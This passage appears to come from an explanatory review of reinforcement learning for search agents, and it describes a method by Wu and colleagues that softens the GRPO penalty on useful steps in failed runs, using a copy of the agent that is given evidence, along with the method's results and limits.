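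Wu and colleagues reduce the penalty on good steps in failed runs. They had a language model collect about five short pieces of evidence for each training question. During training, a copy of the agent sees this evidence, and a program compares how likely the copy and the agent each were to take a given step. In the usual case, where a failed run has a negative advantage, the program multiplies the penalty on that step by

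w = min(P_agent / P_copy, 1 + ε)

where ε limits how much the penalty can grow. If the copy was twice as likely as the agent to take a step, a penalty of −0.775 shrinks to −0.39. If the copy was less likely to take it, the penalty grows.

The agent should not simply imitate a copy of the model that is given the evidence, because that copy needs fewer searches. On 50 training questions, the model averaged 17.7 turns without the evidence and 3.5 with it. Agents trained to match the copy stopped searching too early and did worse than agents trained with ordinary GRPO.

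Wu and colleagues tested their method on BrowseComp, GAIA and FRAMES, a test of factual accuracy and reasoning. After 100 training steps, their 8B model matched or beat one trained with ordinary GRPO for 200 steps, and each step took only about 5% more computation. These tests are closer to deep research than those used for the other four search methods.

The method can reduce a penalty but cannot turn it into a reward, and it does not help when all eight rollouts fail with the same reward. It also depends on the reference answer, because the language model looks for evidence that supports that answer. In the September example, that evidence might be an old article naming Edda Quillon as director, and the copy could then increase the penalty for opening the current staff page.
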